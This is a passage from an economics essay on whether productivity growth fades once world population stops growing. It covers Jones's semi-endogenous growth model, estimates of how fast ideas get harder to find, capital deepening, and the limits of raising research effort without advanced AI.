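A shrinking population also affects growth differently from a small one. A constant population of one billion would progress more slowly than a constant population of ten billion, but it would eventually pass any given income level. If a population started at ten billion and shrank forever, its income would never rise above a certain ceiling. Demographers expect the plateau to last only a few decades unless fertility recovers, so a plateau followed by decline is more realistic than either case alone. If population stayed flat for 50 years and then fell by 1 percent a year forever, all future research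 would equal 150 years of research at today's rate, and income would approach a ceiling 77 percent above its present level.

Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, draws a different lesson from the same mechanism. A larger population produces ideas faster, but it also produces people faster, so each life may be no better than in a smaller population. Population size then determines what Kuruc calls "the speed of history". This fits the idea production function when λ is 1, because A then depends on the total number of years people have lived. A population half as large takes twice as long to reach a given income, but the same number of person-years. On this view, slower growth on a plateau mostly means that the same lives are spread over more centuries. This is less reassuring if population declines forever, because the total number of future lives is then finite.

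### Can a society wait too long?

The analysis so far has assumed that population follows a fixed path. Jones also considers what happens when people choose how many children to have. They divide their time between work and raising children, and they care about their descendants as well as their own consumption. But they ignore the possibility that a child may grow up to have ideas that help other people, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone together.

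Jones compares people's choices about children with those of a hypothetical planner who maximises the welfare of a typical family line and, unlike them, takes into account the ideas that additional people produce. His calibration sets β at 2, λ at 0.75 and life expectancy at 90 years. Without the planner, people spend an eighth of their time on children, broadly defined to include education, and population falls by 0.5 percent a year. The planner would have them spend 46 percent of their time on children. Population would then grow by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent a year, forever. Jones calls this outcome the Expanding Cosmos.

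Jones finds that the planner chooses this path only if he takes over early enough. The outcome depends on x = A^β/N^λ, which is loosely the amount of knowledge per person. TFP growth in this model is 1/x, so an x of 50 means growth of 2 percent. If society adopts the planner's policy when growth has slowed to 1 percent, or even to 0.25 percent, it still reaches the Expanding Cosmos. But once x passes about 1,020, when growth is just under 0.1 percent, the best policy leads to the Empty Planet instead. Under that policy, population growth turns negative at an x of around 1,600, and income rises by only another 31 percent from then on.

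The planner wants more children than parents do only because of the ideas those children would contribute. When the stock of ideas is large and few people are left to add to it, an extra researcher raises everyone's income by only a tiny percentage, so this reason nearly vanishes. The planner then wants about as many children as parents do, which is too few to keep population from shrinking. As population shrinks, there are even fewer people relative to the stock of ideas, which further weakens the case for more children.

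People could still have larger families and restart growth after x had passed 1,020, but by the planner's standard the benefits would no longer justify the time it took. Short delays would not lead to this trap in the model, because the threshold is far away. According to Jones's equations, population would have to fall by 0.5 percent a year for about 240 years to bring TFP growth down from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and by then it would have shrunk by about 70 percent.

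The finding also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value and on how important ideas are to the economy. Jones's main case uses logarithmic utility, in which a given percentage rise in consumption is always worth the same. If he makes extra consumption lose its value somewhat faster than that and keeps his other parameters, there is no Expanding Cosmos, and the planner accepts the Empty Planet from the start. The Expanding Cosmos reappears when he makes ideas much more important. A trap is thus a serious theoretical possibility, but the figure of 0.1 percent should not guide policy.

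### Would fewer people each have more capital?

An obvious objection to Jones's model is that it leaves out machines and buildings. When a population shrinks, those who remain inherit its factories, houses and roads, so each person has more capital to work with. This might keep incomes growing even without new ideas.

*The Effects of Negative Population Growth* (Sasaki and Hoshida, 2016) presents a semi-endogenous model in which income per person keeps growing as population falls. People leave research and technical progress drops to zero, but growth in capital per person keeps raising income per person. Jones points out, however, that the model assumes capital never wears out.

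If population declines at a rate η and capital wears out at a rate δ without being replaced, capital per person changes by η − δ a year. It rises only if population declines faster than capital wears out. Jones puts depreciation at 3 to 5 percent a year or more and population decline at perhaps 1 percent or less, so capital per person can grow only through new investment. In Robert Solow's standard model, people save a fixed share of their income. Each addition to capital per person raises output by less than the one before, while the investment needed to replace worn-out capital rises in proportion to the capital, so capital per person eventually settles at a constant level.

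Population decline raises the level of income per person, but only once. If capital earns a third of income and wears out at 5 percent a year, moving from a constant population to one that falls by 1 percent a year eventually raises income per person by about 12 percent. With growth of 1 percent a year, income per person would rise by as much in about eleven years.

Christiaans (2011), in *Semi-endogenous growth when population is decreasing*, reaches a gloomier result by assuming that firms learn by investing, so that knowledge rises and falls with the total stock of capital. Moderate population decline then makes income per person fall, because society loses know-how as its capital shrinks. Income per person grows in the long run only if population declines faster than

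δ (1 + s / a),

where a measures the direct contribution of capital to output and s the strength of the learning effect. Without any learning effect, this is the Solow model, and the threshold is simply the depreciation rate. Any learning effect raises it.

Daitoh (2020), in *Rates of Population Decline in Solow and Semi-Endogenous Growth Models*, calculates that with depreciation of 5 to 12 percent a year, population would have to fall by roughly 15 to 40 percent a year to meet this condition. A population shrinking by 15 percent a year halves in less than five years. In the UN projections that Daitoh cites for 2020 to 2025, Japan's population shrinks by 0.4 percent a year and Greece's by 0.52 percent.

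Daitoh's thresholds are so high partly because he assumes a very strong learning effect. With some of the same parameters, a slight population decline would eventually make income per person fall by almost 5 percent a year, which Daitoh admits looks too large. The learning effect also implies that people forget how to do things because they own fewer machines, which is odd. But the argument still fails with a weaker learning effect, because the threshold can never drop below the depreciation rate, which is several times faster than any likely population decline.

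Daitoh finds one way to lower the threshold. If raising a child uses up capital, a shrinking population saves some of that capital. In his version of the Solow model, the threshold falls from δ to δ/(1 + b), where b is the cost of a child relative to capital per person. To lower it from 5 percent to 1 percent, a child would have to cost four times as much as the average person's capital. The model also multiplies this cost by population growth instead of by the number of births, so when population falls, the cost becomes negative and adds to capital, even though a real shrinking population still has children to raise.

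Takahashi (2025), in *An optimal growth model in a declining population*, likewise rejects the idea that population decline could make capital per person rise forever in Japan. His figures overstate the gap between depreciation, which he puts at 15 percent a year, and population decline, which he puts at no more than 0.05 percent. His conclusion holds with better figures, because capital wears out at 3 to 5 percent a year, about ten times as fast as Japan's population shrinks.

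Land and minerals do not wear out the way machines do, so the argument might work better for them. Jones replies that a single Robinson Crusoe with the whole Earth to herself would not be extremely rich, because she could not farm, mine and manufacture everything alone. How much the extra resources help depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, scarce labour limits output however plentiful other inputs are, and even infinite capital per person would produce only a finite income.

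## How strong is the evidence that growth depends on the number of researchers?

American research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity has not grown any faster. This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, which means that β, the exponent that makes growth fade when population plateaus, is above zero. It is weaker evidence for the usual value of about 3, because reasonable corrections give values from about 1 to 5.

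### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth of A = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is the growth that an average researcher produces. The number of researchers here is American spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This is how many graduates the money could have hired, so it counts laboratories and computers as extra people.

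The number of researchers rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while total factor productivity growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1 percent a year. At that rate, a country has to double its research every 13 or 14 years to keep growing at the same pace.

The estimate of β follows directly. In the idea production function with λ at 1, research productivity equals αA^(−β), so it falls by β percent whenever A rises by 1 percent. TFP grew by roughly 1.65 percent a year over the period, which gives

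β ≈ 5.1 / 1.65 ≈ 3.1.

*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), by John Fernald and Charles Jones, calculates β more simply. If growth is steady, β is the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of A. With research growing at 4.2 percent a year and A at 1.61 percent, β is 2.6.

Both calculations set λ, which accounts for duplicated work, at 1. If λ is 0.75 instead, β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, drops to a little over 2. Two smooth trends aren't enough to separate these effects. They can mainly be used to estimate the ratio λ/β, which is about a third.

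Rising research alongside flat growth doesn't show that research matters. The same pattern could occur if growth arrived at a fixed rate whatever researchers did, with λ and β both at zero. Evidence that λ is above zero has to come from elsewhere, mostly from studies of firms.

### Chips, crops and drugs

Bloom and his co-authors also studied single industries. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by almost 7 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. But chip density has grown by about 35 percent a year, so the implied β is only 0.2.

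Corn is at the other extreme. Yields have grown by less than 2 percent a year, while research productivity has fallen by 6 to 10 percent a year, depending on how broadly one defines seed research. These rates imply a β of between about 4 and 7. In medicine, research effort rose about ninefold after 1970, and the number of new drugs approved per researcher fell by a factor of five.

β is positive in all these cases, but its size varies widely. Much of the variation comes from the choice of units. If someone measured the stock of ideas by the square of chip density instead of density itself, β would halve, though the chips would be the same. We therefore can't infer much about incomes from a β for transistors or bushels. The relevant value for the plateau is the one for the whole economy.

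The industry studies are meant instead to rule out a rival explanation. In the late 1990s Alwyn Young, Peter Howitt and other economists built fully endogenous models in which a larger population develops a wider range of products. Research is spread across all of them, so each product has as many researchers as before and improves just as fast. Total research therefore rises without raising growth, even though ideas are not getting harder to find. In these models, when population stops rising, the range of products stops widening and growth continues.

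Moore's law is hard to fit into this explanation, because research on one product rose 18-fold without speeding up its improvement. National figures are also hard to fit. If the range of products grows in line with population, growth should depend on the share of people doing research. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) reports that this share has tripled in the American labour force since the 1960s. In 18 rich countries, researchers' share of the population doubled between 1980 and 2010, while TFP growth stayed near 1 percent and then dropped.

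The models could still be right if the number of products grows much faster than the population, but nobody has a good count of products. Research productivity is falling in the aggregate figures, which include new fields, as well as in the industry studies. The industry studies may exaggerate the decline, since industries with decades of data are mature and research might be easier in new fields.

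### How much past growth came from population?

American income per person has grown by 2 percent a year. If λ/β is a third, population growth of 1 percent a year can sustain only about a sixth of that. Jones first tried to account for the rest in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002). He attributed about a third of growth from 1950 to 1993 to rising education, about half to the rising share of people in research, and only 10 to 15 percent to population growth.

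*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) updated the exercise and added better use of talent and capital, for example as barriers to women and black Americans in the professions fell.

| Source of US growth since the 1950s | Percentage points a year |
| --- | --- |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent and capital | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
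| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total growth of income per person | 2.0 |

Of the sources of growth in the table, only population growth can continue forever. People can't spend ever more of their lives in school, and the share of workers in research can't pass 100 percent. By these figures, more than 80 percent of postwar growth came from sources that must eventually run out. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the precise value of β.

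Splitting growth between the last two sources, population and the rising research share, requires an estimate of λ/β. The 0.3 points for population is roughly population growth of 1 percent multiplied by a λ/β of a third, so the accounting applies the estimate and does not test it. If λ/β were 0.6, population would have contributed about 0.6 points and the rising research share about 0.4.

The result is also odd because American growth has been "surprisingly stable" at 2 percent a year over the past 150 years (Jones 2023, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*). If most of that growth came from temporary sources, new ones must have taken over just as old ones faded. That is possible, but a simple fully endogenous model would explain the stability more easily.

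Gordon's estimates, in which TFP growth drops from 2.01 percent a year in 1920–1972 to 0.70 percent in 1972–2014, make growth look less stable. Bloom and his co-authors did not rely on this slowdown, but they noted in an earlier draft that a real slowdown would strengthen their case, and it would do so considerably. If research grew by 4.3 percent a year throughout, research input rose 7.5-fold between 1946 and 1993, the midpoints of Gordon's two periods. By his estimates, TFP roughly doubled over the same years, while its growth rate fell by two thirds. Together these changes imply a β of about 4.6.

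Gordon instead thinks that a cluster of great inventions, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, lifted growth in the middle of the century and could do so only once. The idea production function does not account for such clusters. If he is right, a β calculated from the mid-century peak is too high, because the calculation mistakes the end of an unusual burst for a permanent increase in the difficulty of finding ideas.

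### Could the measurements be wrong?

The research counts are rough. The earlier draft by Bloom and his co-authors put the rise in chip research at 75-fold, against 18-fold in the published article. The blog Nintil points out that the chip result depends heavily on whether Intel is in the sample, and asks whether some companies have got worse at research. The choice of count changes β by less than it changes the rise in research, since a 75-fold rise implies a β of 0.3 for chips instead of 0.2.

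Economy-wide errors matter more. Much invention in the 1930s took place in workshops that never reported a research budget, so part of the measured rise in research may come from counting the kind of work that previously went unrecorded. If true research input grew only half as fast as the official series, β would be about 1.8.

TFP misses much of the value of new products. If true growth had been a steady 3 percent a year, β would be 1.4. But measurement error alone could hardly reduce β to zero, because with λ at 1, true growth would have to be 23 times as fast now as in the 1930s.

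Researchers also need equipment. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Growiec and others that treats research labour and research capital as complements. If equipment doesn't keep pace with the number of researchers, each researcher gets less done, and someone who counts only researchers will conclude that ideas have become harder to find.

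### Are researchers getting worse?

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu think output per researcher has fallen partly because the average researcher has become less able. If the most able people go into research first, tripling the share of workers in research means hiring less able people, which lowers output per researcher even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. This effect stops when the share stops rising.

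Nobody can observe research ability directly, so pay serves as a proxy. The share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10 percent in 1960 to 37 percent in 2017, and earnings among graduates became much more unequal, as one would expect if the additional graduates were less able. Among individuals tracked between 2010 and 2015, those who left research had been earning about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average.

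Ekerdt and Wu's model implies that average ability in research fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Their July 2026 appendix, with data to 2021, gives a fall of 52.6 percent. Bloom and his co-authors' count of researchers would miss this fall because it measures researchers in units of the average male graduate, and the average graduate has changed too.

In their 2024 version, correcting for ability multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85, which adds half a percentage point in Jones's original model. Long-run growth is λn/β, so the correction is equivalent to dividing β by 1.85, which would lower a β of 3.1 to about 1.7.

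The direction of this correction is convincing, but its size is less certain. As the appendix shows, the estimate depends mainly on the widening of graduate pay, and pay can widen for reasons unrelated to ability, such as higher rewards for scarce skills. Other evidence supports the direction. Test scores of young Americans who became scientists or engineers were lower in a cohort surveyed from 1997 than in one surveyed from 1979, with no such change among other workers. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s also received about 43 percent fewer citations per year of patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for grant year.

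Ekerdt and Wu warn that the patent result has another possible explanation. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers may have to learn more before they can add anything. In that case, today's inventors are as able as earlier ones but face harder problems, and their lower output should be counted in β after all.

Where additional researchers come from matters once population stops growing. Those added by population growth are on average as able as existing researchers, but those added by raising the share of people who do research are on average less able. Most of the past increase came from a rising share, so past data understate what a growing population would add.

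### Patents tell a different story

Fort and her colleagues went further and disputed that ideas are getting harder to find. They matched American patents to census records for all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending roughly tripled over that period, and patents per real research dollar rose. They found a decline in patents per dollar only among publicly traded firms, which account for a shrinking share of American patenting. Even at those firms, citations and breakthrough patents per dollar increased.

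A firm that raised its research by 10 percent got about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. Firms whose patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. The decline was in the part of growth that patents did not explain. Fort and her colleagues therefore suspect other causes, such as regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms. They also complain that economists can match any data by choosing a new β for each industry and period.

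Their findings count against the slogan more than against the slowdown. They count patents per researcher, while Bloom and his co-authors measure percentage growth per researcher. A team that produces 100 patents every year has constant productivity by the first measure but falling productivity by the second, because 100 patents are a shrinking fraction of a growing stock. If ideas are measured in patents, a constant number of patents per researcher means that β is 1.

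β is higher when measured in total factor productivity (TFP) than in patents. If 1 percent more patents raises TFP by a third of a percent, a β of 1 in patent units becomes a β of 3 in TFP units. So researchers could be producing patents as easily as ever while growth faded after population levelled off, as Jones predicts. If patents per researcher rise with the stock of patents, β is lower, but it reaches zero only if they rise in proportion to the stock.

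Other causes, such as regulation, would also need to have had very large effects to explain why growth did not rise. With β at zero and λ at 1, tripling research should have raised growth from 2 percent to 6 percent a year, so they would have had to reduce annual growth by 4 percentage points. Even with λ at 0.5, they would have had to reduce it by 1.5 points.

The patent figures do give some evidence about λ. Firms tend to patent more when they do more research, but when their research doubles, their patents increase by much less than that. These are correlations within firms, and a firm's research also helps or hurts others, so the figures do not measure λ for the whole economy. If λ were 0.5, the aggregate data would imply a β of about 1.8.

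Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, offer a possible explanation for how research can become more profitable for firms without total productivity growing faster. Using census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, they found that the return on a firm's own research had risen sharply. But rivals' research had also become more effective, and it made each firm's innovations obsolete sooner. A company can earn a great deal by replacing a competitor's product with a slightly better one, while the economy gains only the slight improvement.

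### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that TFP rises by roughly the same absolute amount each year rather than at a constant rate, as an index might go from 100 to 101 to 102. The yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, but stayed much the same in between. Growth rates therefore drift towards zero even when the yearly increase doesn't shrink.

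In a later paper, *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon report that a Bayesian test on American data favours growth in constant steps over growth in constant percentages, even when they initially assume constant steps are unlikely. Constant steps also fit professional forecasts and TFP series from other countries better. A one-time slowdown like the one Gordon describes would probably also make the test favour constant steps, so the test does not establish that the steps will stay constant.

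An economy grows in constant steps if β is 1 and the number of researchers is fixed. But the number of researchers rose 23-fold. If that many more researchers produce steps of the same size, ideas must be getting harder to find even faster than under constant percentage growth, and the same calculation as before gives a β of about 3.6. In a passage quoted by the blog himaginary (2022), Philippon grants that his model does not necessarily solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

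His evidence therefore supports two different forecasts. If the steps stay constant even when research stops rising, growth that starts at 1 percent is still 0.5 percent after a century on the plateau. If they stayed constant only because research kept rising, they will shrink once it stops rising, and growth after a century is just over 0.2 percent. Research rose throughout the modern period his data cover, so they cannot show which forecast is right.

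### Why don't growing countries grow faster?

Countries with fast-growing populations don't get rich fastest, although one might expect them to if more people meant more ideas. Much of sub-Saharan Africa had rapid population growth but slow income growth in the late twentieth century, while South Korea and Taiwan grew rich as their birth rates fell sharply.

Jones answers that ideas cross borders. Luxembourg, for example, can use antibiotics invented elsewhere. In his 2023 paper, long-run growth in living standards depends on how fast the worldwide number of people searching for ideas grows. A poor country's growth depends mostly on how quickly it adopts what others have found.

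This answer is right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If every country draws on the same ideas, two hundred countries provide close to a single observation. Population and income vary more over thousands of years, but the data are much poorer. Because ideas are shared, American research spending is also only a proxy for the true N. China's research has grown much faster than America's in recent decades, and including it would raise the estimate of β.

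### What a wrong β would do to the forecast

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys the available methods and applies them to American TFP, computer chess and other software. It concludes that statistical techniques alone cannot overcome the problems of measurement and of choosing the right model. That seems fair for the exact value of β, since the data do not show whether it is 1.5 or 4. But a β of zero would require several large errors in the same direction.

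The next table shows what is at stake, with λ at 1 and initial growth of 1 percent.

| β | Where it comes from | Growth after 100 years, constant population | Growth after 100 years, population up 1 percent a year | Income after 100 years, constant population (today = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | constant steps with constant research | 0.50 percent | 1.00 percent | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | Bloom and colleagues, corrected for ability | 0.37 percent | 0.69 percent | 1.8 |
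| 3 | Bloom and colleagues | 0.25 percent | 0.44 percent | 1.6 |
| 4.6 | Gordon's slowdown | 0.18 percent | 0.31 percent | 1.5 |

Growth on the plateau falls by at least half within a century in every row. Income at the end differs only modestly between rows, from 1.5 to 2 times today's level.

A lower β makes the future richer, but the two growth columns show that it also increases the growth lost when population stops rising. With β at 4.6, the plateau lowers growth after a century by only 0.13 percentage points, because growth would have faded anyway. With β at 1, it lowers growth by half a percentage point, and continued population growth would have prevented the slowdown entirely. Ekerdt and Wu's correction therefore improves the overall outlook for growth, but it also strengthens the case that population matters.

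In their first century, none of these forecasts extrapolates the equation far beyond past experience. TFP more than tripled over the decades used to estimate the value of 3.1. On a plateau with β at 3, it would take nearly nine hundred years to triple again.

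## Could growth continue after the peak without advanced AI?

Growth could continue for several decades after population peaks, because only about one person in 670 is a researcher today and that share can rise. Gains from schooling, talent and cities could also extend growth. But each has a limit, so together they can only postpone stagnation.

### How far can the research share rise?

In the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, researchers' share of employment rose from 0.8 percent in 2015 to 1.1 percent in 2024, according to OECD (2026). Technicians and support staff bring the total to almost 1.6 percent. Among countries with data for the whole economy, only Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and South Korea exceed 2 percent.

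Suppose population is constant and the share of workers in research rises fivefold over 50 years, from 1.1 to 5.5 percent. Research input then grows by

ln 5 / 50 ≈ 3.2 percent a year.

With β at 3 and λ at 1, this keeps ideas growing at 3.2 / 3, or about 1.1 percent a year, slightly faster than the 1 percent starting point. Once the share stops rising, growth fades just as it does on an ordinary plateau. Fifty years later it is down to 0.4 percent, the rate it would have reached by year 50 without the surge. Fifty years of rising research therefore delay the slowdown by about fifty years, and eventually leave income higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 5^(1/3), or 1.7.

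The share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100 percent. With research growing at 3 percent a year, the pace needed for 1 percent growth, the share would take 150 years to rise from 1.1 percent to that limit. The practical limit is much lower. Scientists, engineers and computing professionals make up about 7 percent of employment in OECD and EU countries. If all of them did research full time, leaving none to run power stations or maintain software, the share would reach its limit after about 60 years.

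Headcounts also overstate the gain, because the additional researchers tend to be less able. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that tripling the share of American workers in research raised effective input per worker only about 1.5-fold. If that relationship continued, a fivefold rise in headcount would raise effective input only 1.8-fold. Their correction also lowers β to about 1.7, which partly offsets the loss, but the surge would still sustain growth of only about 0.7 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent.

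### Researchers in poorer countries

The number of researchers worldwide grew by 4.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Researchers per million people rose from 1,141 to 1,486, or 3.3 percent a year. About three quarters of the growth therefore came from a rising share of people in research and would have happened even if the population had stayed constant.

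The share of people who work as researchers could still rise a lot. Europe and Northern America have 4,358 researchers per million people, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia 2,100, Central and Southern Asia 353, and sub-Saharan Africa 88. If every region reached the European and North American level, the world would have 2.9 times as many researchers. With β at 3, income would eventually be 43 percent higher than otherwise.

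At their recent pace, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia would reach that level in about 14 years, and Central and Southern Asia, which includes India, in about 49. This is consistent with *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, which says the world's supply of researchers could keep growing fast for "another few decades" as countries such as China and India develop. But much of the catch-up may be over before world population peaks, especially if the peak comes in the 2080s.

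Shrinking populations will also cancel some of the gain from having more researchers per person. If China's population more than halves by 2100, as the UN expects, China will need 2.2 times as many researchers per person just to keep the same number. Population growth in sub-Saharan Africa won't make up the difference if the share of people there who do research stays the same. Another billion people would add only 88,000 researchers, less than 1 percent of the world's roughly 12 million. Whether Africans get the chance to do research matters far more for ideas than how many Africans there are.

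Not every new researcher pushes the frontier forward. If β is 3, a 4.4 percent annual increase in researchers should support growth of about 1.5 percent a year, yet Jones reports that American TFP grew by only 0.6 percent a year from 2003 to 2022, down from 1.1 percent from 1990 to 2003. Research takes time to pay off, and some research in poorer countries adapts existing technology. This is becoming less true of China, where Tsinghua University produced more of the most highly cited STEM papers in 2013–2016 than any other university.

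### Women, schooling and cities

Jones uses the story of Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court, to show that discrimination can waste a great deal of talent. She graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but private employers offered her nothing better than work as a legal secretary. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010.

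Women's share of American inventors has risen more slowly, from 4 percent in 1976 to 12 percent in 2020. At that pace, it would take another two centuries to reach half. Worldwide, women make up 31.4 percent of researchers. If they did research as often as men do now, the number of researchers would rise by 37 percent and income would eventually rise by 11 percent. Spread over 50 years, the income gain would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. The potential is greatest in Eastern Asia, where women are 23.8 percent of researchers and fertility is lowest.

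Recruiting researchers from underrepresented groups has an advantage over simply raising the share of people who do research. Women whom discrimination kept out should be about as able as the men who got in, so average ability need not fall. It could even rise if talented women replace mediocre men. The same applies to children from poor families who never meet an inventor. Jones cites evidence that childhood exposure to inventive careers strongly affects who becomes an inventor.

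Longer schooling can add less to growth in rich countries than it did in the past. Jones assumes that each extra year raises a worker's productivity by about 6 percent. American schooling rose by almost a year per decade in the twentieth century, but has nearly stopped rising among recent cohorts. Repeating the increase for another century would mean starting work about ten years later, and students would probably learn less from each extra year. Poorer countries can still gain a great deal from longer schooling, but most of that gain would come from educating the same people who would fill the research jobs already counted above.

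Urbanisation is another possible source of growth. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones notes that it can continue while population falls, and that this could delay the Empty Planet if people in cities produce more ideas per person than people elsewhere. But more than half of humanity already lives in cities, so even if every idea came from a city, moving everyone there would less than double research input. With β at 3, that would raise income by at most 26 percent.

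### Does ageing bring its own automation?

A population that stops growing also gets older. In *Secular Stagnation? The Effect of Aging on Economic Growth in the Age of Automation*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2017) argued that ageing need not hurt growth, because firms that run short of young workers buy machines instead. They compared 169 countries between 1990 and 2015, measuring ageing by the change in the ratio of people over 50 to people aged 20 to 49.

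Countries that aged faster did not grow more slowly. After adjusting for initial income, population, age structure and region, an extra rise of 0.2 in the ratio went with about 0.6 percentage points more growth in GDP per person a year. This positive link is fragile, since from 2000 to 2015, with the same adjustments, it is too small to distinguish from zero. Simple regressions among 35 OECD countries also show almost no link, but the margin of error, from about half a point less growth a year to half a point more, is too wide to rule out serious harm. Countries where birth rates had fallen quickly also had fewer children to support in these years, which may have temporarily raised GDP per person.

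Fast-ageing countries also installed more industrial robots per hour worked, especially in industries that rely on younger workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model shows how this could offset a loss of labour. Machines do a share θ of all tasks and people do the rest. Output is proportional to

(K/θ)^θ × (L/(1−θ))^(1−θ),

where K is capital and L the number of younger workers. Say machines do 30 percent of tasks, with four times as much capital per automated task as labour per human task. If a tenth of the workers disappear, output falls by 7 percent. Automating just over 5 percent more of all tasks makes up the loss, before counting the cost of doing so. If capital is very plentiful and automation cheap enough, output can end up higher than before.

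Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their evidence is not causal and does not prove that robots are the reason growth did not slow. They cite a study by Maestas, Mullen and Powell that found slower growth in American states that aged faster. They answer that states share much of their technology, so an ageing state automates little more than its neighbours. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

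The more serious problem is that automating production is different from inventing new goods. Henrique Basso and Juan Jimeno built a model in which research can go into either. The World Economic Forum's *Demographics and technology explain secular stagnation and more* describes how having fewer young workers raises wages, which makes automation more profitable and new labour-intensive goods less so. Output grows faster at first. Then invention slows, leaving fewer new goods to automate, and growth ends up lower than before. The model is pessimistic partly because it assumes that robots cannot keep getting cheaper without limit. Basso and Jimeno note that moving workers into research, later retirement or the use of AI in research would reduce the fall in growth.

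*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) examines how ageing and AI affect the capital market. In its model, people who expect to live longer save more, which lowers interest rates, while better AI increases the demand for capital and raises them. An ageing society can therefore finance a lot of automation cheaply. But the output gain from a single improvement in AI is largest at the start and then fades. AI also raises fertility slightly by making people richer, while longer lives lower it. None of these effects makes growth permanent, which would require machines to keep adding to the supply of ideas.

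### Are older societies less inventive?

Ageing might also make the remaining researchers and firms less inventive. The evidence on firms is fairly good. *Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit* (Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin, 2024) attributes roughly half of the long decline in the American start-up rate to slower growth of the labour supply. If 8 percent of firms close every year and firms stay the same size, start-ups must equal 10 percent of existing firms when the workforce grows at 2 percent a year, but only 8 percent when it is constant. Karahan and his colleagues found support for this explanation in differences between states, and in the 1960s and 1970s, when the labour force grew faster and start-ups became more common.

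However, fewer start-ups need not mean fewer ideas. A new restaurant that opens because a town is growing adds little to technology. A fall in start-ups slows growth to the extent that new firms try things old ones won't, and the start-up rate doesn't measure how often they do.

Headlines overstate the evidence on ageing scientists. In a May 2026 *Science* paper, Haochuan Cui and colleagues analysed the careers of 12.5 million scientists. They call a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the older work it drew on. As scientists age, their papers become less disruptive but combine existing ideas in more new ways, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site. With each year of age, the papers they cite are also about a month older on average.

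Disruptiveness declines even among 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years, so early departures from academia cannot fully explain the decline. The biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, suspects that disruptive researchers may leave early. A better objection is that the disruption index seems to pick up citation habits as much as breakthroughs. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) shows that a paper can score as disruptive with only three later papers involved. By this measure, the most disruptive countries are Iraq and Nigeria, where more than half of papers qualify, against 27 percent in China.

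*The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same index, so its findings have the same problem. It reports that scientists who keep moving between fields are about as disruptive late in their careers as specialists are at the start. If that holds up, the decline has more to do with how people work than with age. Scientists who switch fields have become rarer, though, and they publish less.

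Even if ageing does make researchers less productive, the long-run damage would be limited, because a population's age structure eventually stabilises. A 10 percent fall in their productivity would have the same effect as losing a tenth of them once. With β at 3, income would end up 3.5 percent lower than otherwise.

Pensions and care could compete with research for money. About 17 percent of Americans were 65 or over in 2022, and Yango cites a projection of 23 percent by 2050. So far, world spending on research has continued to grow faster than GDP, rising from 1.71 to 1.92 percent of it between 2015 and 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division. Europe, Northern America and Eastern Asia all had large increases, though their populations are ageing. But a fivefold increase in researchers, at the present cost per researcher relative to income, would take nearly 10 percent of GDP while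 spending on pensions and care was also rising.

### Postponed or prevented?

In the next table, growth starts at 1 percent and population stays constant, with β at 3 and λ at 1. The last row combines worldwide catch-up with a fivefold rise in the research share everywhere, which together multiply research input almost 15-fold.

| Research input | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Growth after 200 years | Income after 100 years (today = 1) |
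| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.40 percent | 0.25 percent | 0.14 percent | 1.6 |
| World reaches Europe and Northern America's level over 50 years | 0.79 percent | 0.36 percent | 0.17 percent | 2.0 |
| Fivefold rise over 50 years | 1.06 percent | 0.41 percent | 0.18 percent | 2.3 |
| Both, over 90 years | 1.0 percent | 0.77 percent | 0.23 percent | 2.7 |

The last row assumes that the extra researchers are as good as today's, and is close to the most that people could achieve without advanced AI. The second row is more realistic. In that case, people in a hundred years would be about a quarter richer than with constant research, but growth would still fade.

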